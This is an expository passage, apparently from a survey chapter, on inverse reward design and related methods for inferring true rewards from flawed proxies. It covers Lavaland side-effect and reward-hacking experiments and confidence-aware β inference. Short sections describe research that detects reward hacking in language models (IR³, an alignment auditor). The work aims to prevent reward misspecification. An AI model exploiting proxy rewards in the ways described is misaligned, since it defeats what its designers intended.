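Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found by experiment that including the candidate's own behaviour helped, and the small map suggests why. Suppose the robot draws two proxies and both happen to ignore grass. Under the hypothesis that Alice minds grass, both sampled behaviours are poor. Including the candidate's own behaviour then changes the estimated probability of her actual proxy from 23.6, an impossible value, to 0.96.

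This extra term differs between copies of the paper. The preprint has θ·Φ_θ, with no exponential. The conference version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has exp(θ·Φ_θ), without β, and an HTML rendering of the preprint has exp(β θ·Φ_θ). Only the last can be right for all β, because the sum approximates an integral whose integrand has that form.

On the small map, if Alice minds grass, θ·Φ_θ is −10.07, while the exponentials in the sum are below 0.0001. The version without an exponential therefore gives a negative normaliser, and so a negative probability. The version without β is correct when β = 1, but at β = 2 its extra term is over 20,000 times too large. With either misprint, a shift in the features also no longer cancels out, so it changes the posterior.

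### Pretending to have seen demonstrations

The second approximation compares Alice's proxy with other trajectories instead of other proxies:

Z(θ) = [Σ exp(θ·Φ(ξ))]^β

where the sum runs over the trajectories available in training. The likelihood becomes exp(β θ·Φ̃) / Z(θ).

This is a familiar expression. If a person gives n demonstrations whose average features are Φ̄, the maximum-entropy model assigns them a probability of

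∏ P(ξ_i | θ) = exp(n θ·Φ̄) / [Σ exp(θ·Φ(ξ))]^n

The two are the same when n = β and Φ̄ = Φ̃. So the robot can plan with the proxy in the training environment, treat the resulting features as if they came from β human demonstrations, and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. A larger β means more trust in the designer and therefore more imagined demonstrations, though β need not be a whole number. On the small map, this gives the same 98% as the exact calculation, but only because the two hypotheses are symmetric on that map.

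The gradient of the log-likelihood has the usual form,

β(Φ̃ − E_θ[Φ])

and it is zero at θ = θ̃, since Φ̃ is by definition the average behaviour under the proxy. With a flat prior, then, the proxy is itself a MAP estimate. A robot that kept only the single best θ, as the arms that learn from pushes do, could get back exactly the reward that Alice wrote and gain nothing.

The benefit comes from the rest of the posterior, which is narrow where the training trajectories differ and flat where they don't. This is because the second derivative is −β times the covariance of the features across those trajectories. If no training trajectory touches lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect the likelihood. If two sensors always agree in training, the robot learns the sum of their weights but not how that sum is divided between them, which matters once the sensors disagree. Both side effects and reward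 hacking can therefore come from features, or combinations of features, that didn't vary in training.

### A map with lava

Alice's robot now moves to a new map with no grass. One route reaches the target in 4 steps and crosses one cell of lava, and the other goes around the lava in 8 steps. The candidates for the weight on lava are −10, 0 and +10, each with a prior probability of one third. Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0 because she never thought about it.

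Both routes on the training map had a lava count of zero. The lava weight multiplies that count, so all three candidate weights give Alice's proxy the same probability, and the posterior over the lava weight equals the prior.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally uses the middle column and drives through the lava. A robot that maximises its average reward over the posterior does the same, because this amounts to planning with the average weights, and the average weight on lava is zero. Its uncertainty about the weights therefore has no effect on its plan. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −14 for driving through the lava with −8 for going round, and goes round.

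How cautious the robot is depends on the prior. If the candidate weights on lava were −1, 0 and +1, the worst case for the lava route would be −5 and the robot would drive through. The training environment leaves the weight on lava uncertain, but the designer of the prior has to specify how bad lava might be.

### Planning for the worst case

In practice, the robot draws a set of weights θ_i from the posterior and chooses the trajectory

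ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i θ_i·Φ(ξ)

This rule depends on where each feature's scale starts, a defect that average-reward planning doesn't have. Suppose the ground is unchanged but the lava sensor reads one lower than before on every route, so it gives 0 for the route through the lava and −1 for the route around it. The lava route now earns −4 under every candidate, while the route around earns 2, −8 or −18. The robot compares the worst cases, −4 and −18, and drives into the lava.

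The shift adds a different amount of reward for each θ_i. Within one θ_i this makes no difference, since every route gains the same amount, but the minimum compares rewards across different θ_i. In general, if a shift sets all the features of one option to zero, the robot picks that option unless some other option beats it under every θ_i. Rewards are relative, so the robot needs a reference point c_i for each set of weights, and it maximises the minimum of θ_i·Φ(ξ) − c_i. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

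- **The starting state.** Its reward is set to zero under every θ_i. When the weights disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- **The training behaviour.** Here c_i = θ_i·Φ̃, so the robot falls back on matching the features that the proxy would have produced in training.
- **All the other trajectories.** Here c_i is the logarithm of Σ exp(θ_i·Φ(ξ)), which turns the score into log P(ξ | θ_i). The robot looks for trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under every θ_i.

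With the training behaviour as reference, shifting the sensor doesn't change the result. The shifted sensor would also have read −1 throughout training, so after subtraction the route through the lava still has a count of 1 and the route around it still has 0. This reference worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute that to the similarity between their training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a route much like the ones in training. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

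They also compared taking the minimum once for the whole trajectory with taking it separately at each time step. The per-step minimum is more pessimistic, since a different θ_i can be the worst one at each step, but it was substantially more robust. Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and the robot has drawn only two sets of weights, one with −10 for lava and +10 for ice and the other with the signs reversed. The two cells add up to 0 under both sets, so the route looks safe under the whole-trajectory minimum. The per-step minimum gives each cell −10. With the whole-trajectory minimum, the robot needs a single draw that assigns low reward to every unfamiliar terrain, and a small sample may not contain one.

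### Lavaland

The experiments take place in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, generated so that neighbouring cells tended to be alike.

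In two of the four variants, the robot had features that identified the terrain, and the researchers drew the proxy at random:

- **Side effects.** There was a feature for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared in training.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each supplied three features, for dirt, grass and target. They agreed throughout training, but in the test lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.

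In the reward-hacking variant, a robot that relies on the wrong sensor heads for the lava as if it were the target. Under inverse reward design, a reward with the same weights on the other sensor is just as likely, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

The other two variants took away the convenient features. Each terrain produced observations from its own Gaussian distribution in 50 dimensions, and no feature marked lava. The designer had in mind +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. She could turn these values into a proxy in two ways:

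- **Raw observations.** The researchers sampled 1,000 observations of the three familiar terrains and fitted a linear function that predicts reward directly from the 50 numbers.
- **Classifier features.** They trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then put the designer's values on the labels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that planned for the worst case over the posterior, using each of the two approximate normalisers. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava on the test map.

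Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both variants with terrain features. Results were essentially the same with raw observations, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. The classifier variant was much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because it evaluated a cell only after classifying it, and the classifier had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference used behaviour planned on the classified terrain, which is a non-linear function of the observations. It had to find a linear reward that reproduced this behaviour and also determine how uncertain to be about that reward.

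The results show that one inference method can guard against two kinds of mistake. But the measure doesn't include whether or how quickly the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers had also chosen their planning settings in a trial on the side-effect and reward-hacking features, so the results for those two variants are not a fully independent test.

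### Why a robot can avoid lava it has no feature for

Suppose a sensor returns two numbers for each cell, and the second stays close to zero on dirt, grass and the target. Training then barely constrains the weight on that second number. If lava gives a high second number, some plausible weights make lava very bad and others make it very good, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it. The robot can do this without identifying lava, as long as lava's readings differ from those of the familiar terrains in a direction that training left unconstrained. With 50 dimensions, there are many such directions.

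Inverse reward design can fail to avoid lava that doesn't look different in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if terrain is described by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would represent the true one well. Suppose the colour of lava is exactly halfway between the colours of dirt and the target. Every linear reward then gives lava the average of what it gives the other two. If the robot has learned that the target is worth 1 and dirt 0.1, it is certain that lava is worth 0.55. Every set of weights in the posterior gives lava this value, so its worst-case reward is the same as its average reward, and the robot prefers lava to dirt.

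### What the method still assumes

Inverse reward design allows the designer's written reward to be wrong, even badly wrong outside the training environment, as long as it led to good behaviour inside it. However, the true reward, or something close to it, must still have a reasonable probability under the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method cannot be expected to perform well otherwise.

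The earlier cup example shows how this can fail. The robot measures only height and chooses among three paths, at heights 0, 1 and 2, the lowest of which tips the cup. The designer cares only about tilt but can reward only height, so she tries weights on height until the cup stays level and settles on 3. Under the agent model, the robot then takes the lowest path about once in 425 trips. Her proxy earns nearly all the true reward available in training, so the central assumption holds almost perfectly.

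With β = 10, a flat prior and the maximum-entropy approximation, the posterior probability that she does not prefer height is below 1 in 100,000. If the next kitchen has a path at height 3 that tips the cup, that path scores highest under every plausible weight, so a robot planning for the worst case chooses it. The robot has allowed for an error in the number she wrote for height, but not for the possibility that she cared about something else.

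The robot also needs to know the environment in which Alice wrote the proxy and the agent she wrote it for. She may have tuned her reward for a slow learner by adding a small bonus for a useful intermediate step, like the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' simulations. A robot that believes she was writing for a near-perfect planner could wrongly infer that she values that step in itself.

The method also assumes that her mistakes fit the Boltzmann model. Suppose she minds grass but leaves it out of the proxy from habit. On the small map, the robot would then be 98% sure that she doesn't mind it. The robot treats an omission about familiar terrain as evidence of what she wants, but not an omission that the training environment could not have exposed, as with lava. With a lower β, the robot would allow more for her mistakes but learn less from what she got right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues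 describe their error model as relatively simple and name systematic, biased errors as future work.

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. In the map with lava, if the unfamiliar cell were worth +10, the robot would still go round and lose 14. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a cautious robot would also avoid. They expect that using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions will be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* takes up this approach. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments and combines them as observations of one true reward.

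Solving a planning problem for each proxy also limits the method to small environments unless the robot can plan approximately. No human designer took part in the Lavaland experiments. The researchers drew the proxies at random or set their values in advance, so the results do not test whether people's mistakes in writing reward functions resemble the mistakes the model assumes.

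## Several proxy rewards and questions to the designer

A single proxy is evidence only of the behaviour the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. Later methods collect more evidence by asking her to write several proxies, choose between rewards the robot suggests, or revise her reward for environments where the robot expects it to fail. All three keep the central assumption of inverse reward design, that she tends to write proxies that work well where she tests them.

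### One reward for each environment

Designers usually tune one reward until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate proxy θ̃_i for each environment M̃_i. They assume that, given her true reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment. The likelihoods then multiply:

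P(θ | θ̃_1, …, θ̃_N) ∝ P(θ) ∏ exp(β θ·Φ̃_i) / Z_i(θ)

The product runs over the N environments. Φ̃_i holds the features of the best trajectory for θ̃_i in M̃_i, and Z_i(θ) is the normaliser, which the robot again approximates by sampling proxies. The robot then plans with the posterior mean.

Suppose Alice's robot has two training maps, each with a shortcut over grass. Each step has a reward of −1, and her true weight on a grass cell is −3.

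| Map | Steps saved by the short cut | Cells of grass on it | What Alice wants | Grass weight she writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 4 | 2 | Go round | −10 |
| Verge | 4 | 1 | Take the short cut | −1 |

Each proxy works on its own map and fails on the other. Their average, −5.5, would send the robot round on the verge, which is also wrong. Now suppose the true weight is equally likely at first to be −1, −3 or −10, and Alice's proxies come from the same three numbers. With β = 2, the posterior probability of −3 is 96%, although she never wrote that number. The robot compares the behaviour her proxies produce, and −3 is the only candidate that produces both behaviours.

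Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first study, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights for a grid world, once for five maps separately and once for all five together. In the second, 60 participants did the same for a simulated seven-jointed arm, with weights on its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid world, participants gave separate design an average rating of 5.49 for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for joint design.

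Part of that gain could have come from the Bayesian inference, which the usual process lacks. So the researchers also computed a posterior from each participant's single joint reward. This reduced the regret of joint design, but separate design still did significantly better.

Three further studies, with 80 participants each, varied the grid worlds. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With all five on every map, the designer has to weigh them all at once even when designing separately, and with only two the trade-off is trivial. Separate design lowered regret with three, five, seven or nine maps, but was significantly faster only with five. Maps on which few rewards produced the right path took longer to design for but gave the robot more information.

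In all of these studies, the researchers showed participants a target trajectory produced by optimising a hidden reward. Participants did not have to express their own preferences, let alone preferences that had no slider.

### When no weight fits both maps

A third map, used in place of the park, has the same short cut as the verge, which saves 4 steps and crosses one cell of grass. On this map, however, the grass is newly sown, which the robot's sensors cannot detect. Alice gives grass a weight of −10 here, to keep the robot off the seedlings, and −1 on the verge. No single weight on grass can make the robot avoid the short cut on one map and take it on the other, because the two choices look identical to the robot.

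The posterior for −3 is now 98%, slightly higher than when −3 was correct. Under −1 or −10, one of her two proxies would be a serious mistake, while under −3 the mistake is mild. The robot therefore settles on −3 and drives over the seedlings. The average probability of her two proxies over the three hypotheses fell from 8% to 1%, but the posterior doesn't reflect this drop.

With the ordinary process, Alice would have found that no single weight works on both maps. Designing a reward for each map separately saves her that frustrating search, but it also keeps her from discovering that the robot lacks a feature. Her recorded proxies still contradict each other, so a designer who checked the final weights on every training map would find the problem.

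### Choosing between rewards

Separate proxies still concern only the best behaviour in each environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, adds comparisons between suboptimal behaviours. In their example, Alice programs an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. When she gives weight only to price, the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. The assistant had not wrongly chosen an overnight flight, so she never added a penalty for them, and it wrongly chooses one on its next purchase.

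Her final reward shows only that the $7 flight was best. The robot can learn more by removing that flight from the options and asking her to choose between two reward functions. With the first, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the second, an $8 daytime flight. If she picks the second, she probably minds overnight flights.

To choose a query q, the robot computes how much information it expects her answer θ̃ to give about θ:

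I(q) = H[θ̃ | q] − E(H[θ̃ | q, θ])

H is the entropy of her answer, and E averages over the current posterior for θ. The first term is large when the robot can't predict her answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew θ, because her choice is noisy.

Suppose the robot thinks two hypotheses are equally likely, that the designer would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight and that she doesn't care. With β = 2, she picks the daytime reward 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 2% under the second. The robot's uncertainty about her answer is 0.99 bits, of which 0.33 is noise in her choice, so her answer provides 0.66 bits of information on average. A choice between two equally good flights would have the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit, but all of it would be noise, so her answer would provide no information.

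Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of query. A discrete query is a short list of complete reward functions. Searching every possible list is infeasible, so the robot builds one greedily, at each step adding the reward function that most increases the expected information. In a feature query, the robot fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the remaining few, for instance with sliders, while watching how the behaviour changes. The robot chooses which features' weights Alice sets and what values the other weights take.

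Short lists also make the normaliser easier to compute, because it sums only over the rewards on the list, and the robot can plan with each of them before the questions begin. Comparisons can also reveal much more than asking for the best proxy. If Alice never made mistakes, asking her for the best of ten proxies would have ten possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs could reveal any of about 3.6 million orderings.

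The researchers ran the method in one training environment, then planned with the posterior mean in 100 others and measured regret. One domain had 100 flights with 20 features each. The other was a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot and cold objects, where the robot should approach the hot ones and avoid the cold ones. In both domains, the simulated designer answered according to the model the robot assumed.

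Even randomly chosen short lists gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five queries, though a long list was better for the first query. Actively chosen lists did substantially better than random ones, and the greedy search did as well as a search over 10,000 random lists. Feature queries worked well even when the designer set only one weight at a time.

In one test, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features, while the queries offered only linear rewards. A robot that considered quadratic rewards could still infer the true one from the answers. A robot that considered only linear rewards could not represent the true one, and it ended up with low entropy and high regret because the questions had made it confident in a wrong reward. It still made good progress by the information criterion, which measures how much the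 posterior narrows.

Alice's answers could in principle expose the error by being less probable than the model predicts, but the method doesn't check for this. It also gives her no way to reject every option. If both rewards in a query would make the robot spill her coffee, she still has to pick one, and the robot updates its weights based on her choice.

### Environments the designer has not considered

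Questions about one environment still can't reveal the weight on something it lacks, such as lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and propose choosing the environments as well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) supports this idea by proving that combining two sources of data narrows the possible rewards if each source rules out some that the other allows. Within one environment, though, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities, so data from several environments should help more.

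In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot picks the environments. The designer writes a proxy reward for the current set of environments. The robot then updates its posterior and proposes another environment, in which she revises her reward. She can write one reward for the whole set or a separate one for the new environment.

The robot wants the environment that should reduce its uncertainty about θ the most:

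f(M) = H[θ | proxies so far] − E(H[θ | proxies so far, next proxy in M])

To keep the computation manageable, the method looks only one round ahead and assumes that the next proxy will equal the true reward. Each proposal still requires solving 32,000 planning problems, one for each of 500 posterior samples in each of 64 candidate environments, which took about four minutes.

An environment scores well when the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour in it. In the earlier example, the weight on lava could be −10, 0 or +10. On a map with a short cut through lava, a weight of −10 sends the robot round and the other two send it through, so the robot would propose that map and Alice would see the problem before deployment. This requires someone to have put lava into the simulator. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the development environments include every situation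 the robot will meet later.

The experiments used a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other vehicles. With simulated designers, the environments the method proposed led to lower regret than random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

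In a second study, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three ways of choosing environments. There was no true reward to compare with, so the researchers counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The robot's proposals led to the fewest violations. The experts also judged that the car behaved worse in the proposed environments than in the crowded ones, as it should if the search finds failures. In several of the environments they rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven criteria, for example when it narrowly missed another vehicle. A search for violations alone would not have found these cases.

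He and Dragan assume that some θ* produces the right behaviour in every development and deployment environment. When that is false, a new environment can at least show the designer a failure that she can't fix by reweighting the existing features. She can then add a feature, and the robot recomputes its posterior over the larger space from all the earlier proxies. But the designer has to notice that a feature is missing, because the robot's criterion for proposing environments doesn't account for missing features. Two kitchens that offer paths of the same lengths and heights have the same expected information, even if the cup tips in only one of them. The robot therefore has no reason to propose the kitchen that would reveal the omission, and the designer discovers the omission only by luck.

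### Sources that conflict

Each of these methods multiplies the likelihoods of separate pieces of evidence. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider the case where one source is interpreted using a wrong model of the person. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Perhaps she said it to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily but gives in to temptation. If one method learns from her words and another from her choices, at least one of them is confidently wrong.

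Suppose there are three hypotheses about what she wants most, with equal priors.

| What she wants most | Posterior from her words | Posterior from her choices | Likelihoods multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 98% | 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| Pasta | 2% | 2% | 99.5% |
| Cake | 0.0001% | 98% | 0.2% |

Both sources assign pasta a low probability, but each assigns an even lower one to the other's most probable option. If her words were right, combining the sources has lowered the probability of the truth from 98% to 0.2%. More evidence of the same two kinds would lower it further.

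A standard alternative treats the two inferred weight vectors as measurements of θ* with a fixed Gaussian error. The posterior is then centred halfway between them, and its width depends only on the assumed error, so the robot is equally certain whether the two vectors agree or disagree.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, mixes the behaviours that the two rewards produce instead of multiplying likelihoods. It generates each sample of θ in three steps:

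1. Draw a fraction b at random between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, with about a fraction b planned for the first reward and the rest for the second.
3. Run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the mixed set and keep the fitted weights.

The fitted weights reproduce the average features of the mixed set, so every sampled reward leads to average features on the straight line between those of the two input rewards. If the true reward is linear in the features, its value along that line is lowest at one end. A robot that follows any sampled reward therefore does at least as well, on average, as one that follows the worse of the two input rewards.

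The guarantee fails if the true reward depends on something the robot doesn't measure. In the earlier variant of the cup example, only the middle of three paths tips the cup. If one input reward favors the lowest path and the other the highest, an even mixture again gives a fitted weight of zero on height. A robot that follows the maximum-entropy policy for this weight takes each path a third of the time, so it tips the cup on a third of its trips, although neither input reward would have led it to take the middle path.

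The method also can't include behaviour that neither source recommends. A variant builds every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, then mixes the behaviours that all these rewards produce. This covers the case where different weights are wrong in different sources.

The two versions behaved differently in a simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The planner favoured actions that kept options open. With the original method, the robot made dough, which could still become either cake or toast. With the variant, it left the flour alone, because both rewards of 3 might be errors, in which case pasta would be best. Both responses are reasonable, and a designer has to decide how far to trust what the sources agree on. In other trials, the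 robot sometimes did nothing under either version, because the fitted weights penalised dough.

A conflict between two sources shows that some assumption is wrong, and the mixture keeps the robot from becoming certain of either answer. But two sources that omit the same feature can agree perfectly, and their agreement then makes the robot more confident.

### Recent work and rewards written by programs

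Besides the computation that planning requires, the survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) lists simplified assumptions about rewards and environments as an obstacle to inverse reward design in complex settings. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also start from a flawed written reward but handle it differently.

Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and add a correction learned from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The correction applies to individual transitions from one state to the next, because a proxy that leads to very bad behaviour may be wrong about only a few of them. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from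 scratch. The correction can do more than reweight the designer's features, so it could penalise a spill that those features miss, provided the recorded state includes the tilt of the cup.

Programs now write reward functions too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 published methods that generate and revise rewards automatically in a common framework. (It abbreviates iterative reward design to IRD, the usual abbreviation for inverse reward design.) The researchers compared six of the methods and tested 30 design choices, most of which had small or inconclusive effects. In a preliminary study with two human judges, some generated rewards led to unnatural or even harmful behaviour that earned high benchmark scores.

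The central assumption of inverse reward design fits a program that tries many rewards and keeps the best performer, perhaps better than it fits a human designer. But the program chooses rewards by their benchmark score, so the reward it keeps is evidence about that score, and about what people want only to the extent that the score measures it.

A generated reward can also have the wrong terms. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) took generated rewards that had produced poor drivers in a racing game and retuned only their weights to agree with a better reward. This worked in one case, but in another the driver finished in better positions and collided more often. A missing term would produce that result, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

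In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives a description of a traffic scenario and the user's request, writes a paragraph describing the intended behaviour, and sets the weights of a self-driving car's cost function to whole numbers from 0 to 10. This produces one proxy per scenario, as in divide-and-conquer design. The model can reweight the existing cost terms, but its instructions don't let it add new ones, so its paragraph may describe behaviour that no choice of weights can express.

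*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair et al., 2025) uses two language models instead of weights. The first questions a user about examples of an agent's behaviour and helps her work out what she prefers. The second reads the conversation and scores new behaviour on her behalf. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9–12% more accurate than a similar system without the reflective conversation. A user who cares about tilt can mention it, but the scoring model still needs a description of the behaviour that includes tilt.

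Other researchers infer language models' objectives from their behaviour rather than from a written reward. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind a model trained on human feedback and splits it into a legitimate part and a part that rewards hacking. It then proposes four ways to retrain the model, such as optimising only the legitimate part or capping the other, all of which depend on the split being correct.

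*The Alignment Auditor* applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models. It treats a posterior that narrows over successive rounds of evidence as a sign that ambiguity is falling, and it also uses separate diagnostics based on uncertainty. But ambiguity can also fall when every candidate reward is wrong, as it did for Alice's robot and the newly sown grass.

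## Asking whether any hypothesis explains the person

Bayes' rule only compares a robot's hypotheses with one another. To check whether any of them explains the person, the robot can infer β along with the reward weights θ and treat a low β for every θ as a warning that none does.

### Predicting where a pedestrian will walk

Roboticists first used β this way to keep flying robots clear of people. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. The quadcopter predicts each of her steps with the Boltzmann model, assuming that she is heading for a known goal by the most direct route. It then looks for a path with at most a 1% predicted chance of collision. If she walks round a coffee spill that the quadcopter can't detect, the prediction is wrong and the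 path may not be safe.

Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient and read a low value as a sign that the person is irrational. Fisac and colleagues instead call it model confidence. Someone who avoids a spill is behaving sensibly, and her steps look random only under a model that leaves out the spill.

After each step u from position x, the quadcopter updates its belief b about β:

b′(β) ∝ P(u | x; β, θ) b(β)

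About ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, were enough in practice, so the update is fast.

Suppose her goal is 5 metres away and she can step one metre forwards, backwards, left or right. A sideways step makes her whole walk about 1.1 metres longer. With β = 10, the model gives a forward step a probability above 99.99% and a step to the left 0.002%. With β = 0.05, the probabilities are 26% and 25%. If the quadcopter starts with even odds between these two values, one forward step raises the probability of β = 10 to 79%, and a second to 94%. A single step to the left then cuts it to about 0.05%. One unexpected step is therefore enough to undo the confidence built up over several, and the quadcopter immediately allows for a much wider range of movements. Between updates, it also moves its belief slightly towards an even spread, so that old observations count for less and it can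 regain confidence once she has passed the spill.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared a version that adapted β with two that kept it fixed, at 0.05 and at 10. When the quadcopter knew everything relevant, all three performed about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the quadcopter didn't model, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its target sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to people. When people walked to a goal the quadcopter didn't know about, all three kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, so the test provides little evidence about how these versions would perform when people and robots adjust to each other.

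Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) analysed the safety of the combined system more fully in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* and flew a real quadcopter near a pedestrian. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the method's inference with hardware acceleration.

### A joint belief over θ and β

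The quadcopter uses β to predict a person it has to avoid. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to a robot arm that learns its own reward from a person's pushes, and Bobu and colleagues extended it to demonstrations in their 2020 paper. The robot keeps a probability for every pair of θ and β. After a demonstration ξ, it computes

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) b(θ, β)

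where P is the Boltzmann model.

Every θ has length one. Otherwise, a difference in β between two hypotheses might reflect only the scale of their weights. With the length fixed, β measures how strongly the person's behaviour follows the trade-off between features that θ describes.

The earlier example of the detour shows what the extra variable does. The detour is both longer and higher than the ordinary paths, yet with β fixed at 5 the height hypothesis reached 92%. Now let β be 0.1, 1 or 5 for each of the two hypotheses, whose weight vectors are equally long, with all six combinations equally likely at first. After the detour, their probabilities are:

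| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height hypothesis | 39% | 14% | 0.04% |
| Length hypothesis | 38% | 9% | 0.003% |

The height hypothesis now has a total probability of 53%, so the robot has learned almost nothing about the weights, but it has learned that β is probably low under every hypothesis. If she had taken the low path, the most probable combination would have been the height hypothesis with β = 5.

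Bobu and colleagues turn this into a rule. The robot finds the most probable β for each θ and raises a flag if every value is below a threshold ε. With ε = 1, the robot flags the detour but not the low path.

Repeated detours now do much less harm than before. If she takes the detour five times, the probability of the height hypothesis rises only to about 55%, whereas with β fixed at 5 it would exceed 99.999%. It still drifts upward because even at β = 0.1 the detour is slightly more probable under the height hypothesis, and after a hundred detours the robot would assign it a probability of about 97%. Including a lower β in the list slows the drift further, but only β = 0 removes it. The flag stays up throughout, so a robot that checks it could detect that the 97% is unreliable.

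How a robot should respond to a flag depends on the task. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask what she meant, while one doing a chore near her could dismiss the input and carry on. A robot could also skip the threshold, average over β and choose the plan with the highest expected reward. If all the probability is on β = 0, every θ predicts her behaviour equally well, so the posterior over θ equals the prior and the robot in effect ignores what she did.

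Most Bayesian methods leave the choice of β to the designer. Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong value in grid worlds and found that it depends on the amount of data. With few demonstrations, their method did best when it assumed a less reliable expert than the real one. Overall, a slight underestimate of β seemed to do less harm than an overestimate.

### Twelve people and four scenarios

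To test the joint inference on real demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a high shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot always used the same three features: how efficient the motion was, how far the cup was from the table and how close it came to the laptop. It chose among 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the weights had the same sign, so the robot couldn't explain an inefficient path as a preference for inefficiency.

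The researchers changed what they asked people to do:

| Instruction | Did the robot measure it? | Posterior after one demonstration | Posterior after all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Usually the right weights, with high β | The right weights, with β about 1 |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear favourite, low β | No clear favourite, β even lower |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Sometimes the laptop weights with high β, sometimes low β for all weights | Low β, slightly higher for the laptop weights |
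| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several plausible weight vectors | The right weights, with fairly high β |

The first two scenarios came out as the researchers predicted. Ten of the 12 laptop demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, so the most probable β fell from 100 for a single good demonstration to about 1 for the whole set. The robot was still more certain of the weights after seeing all 12.

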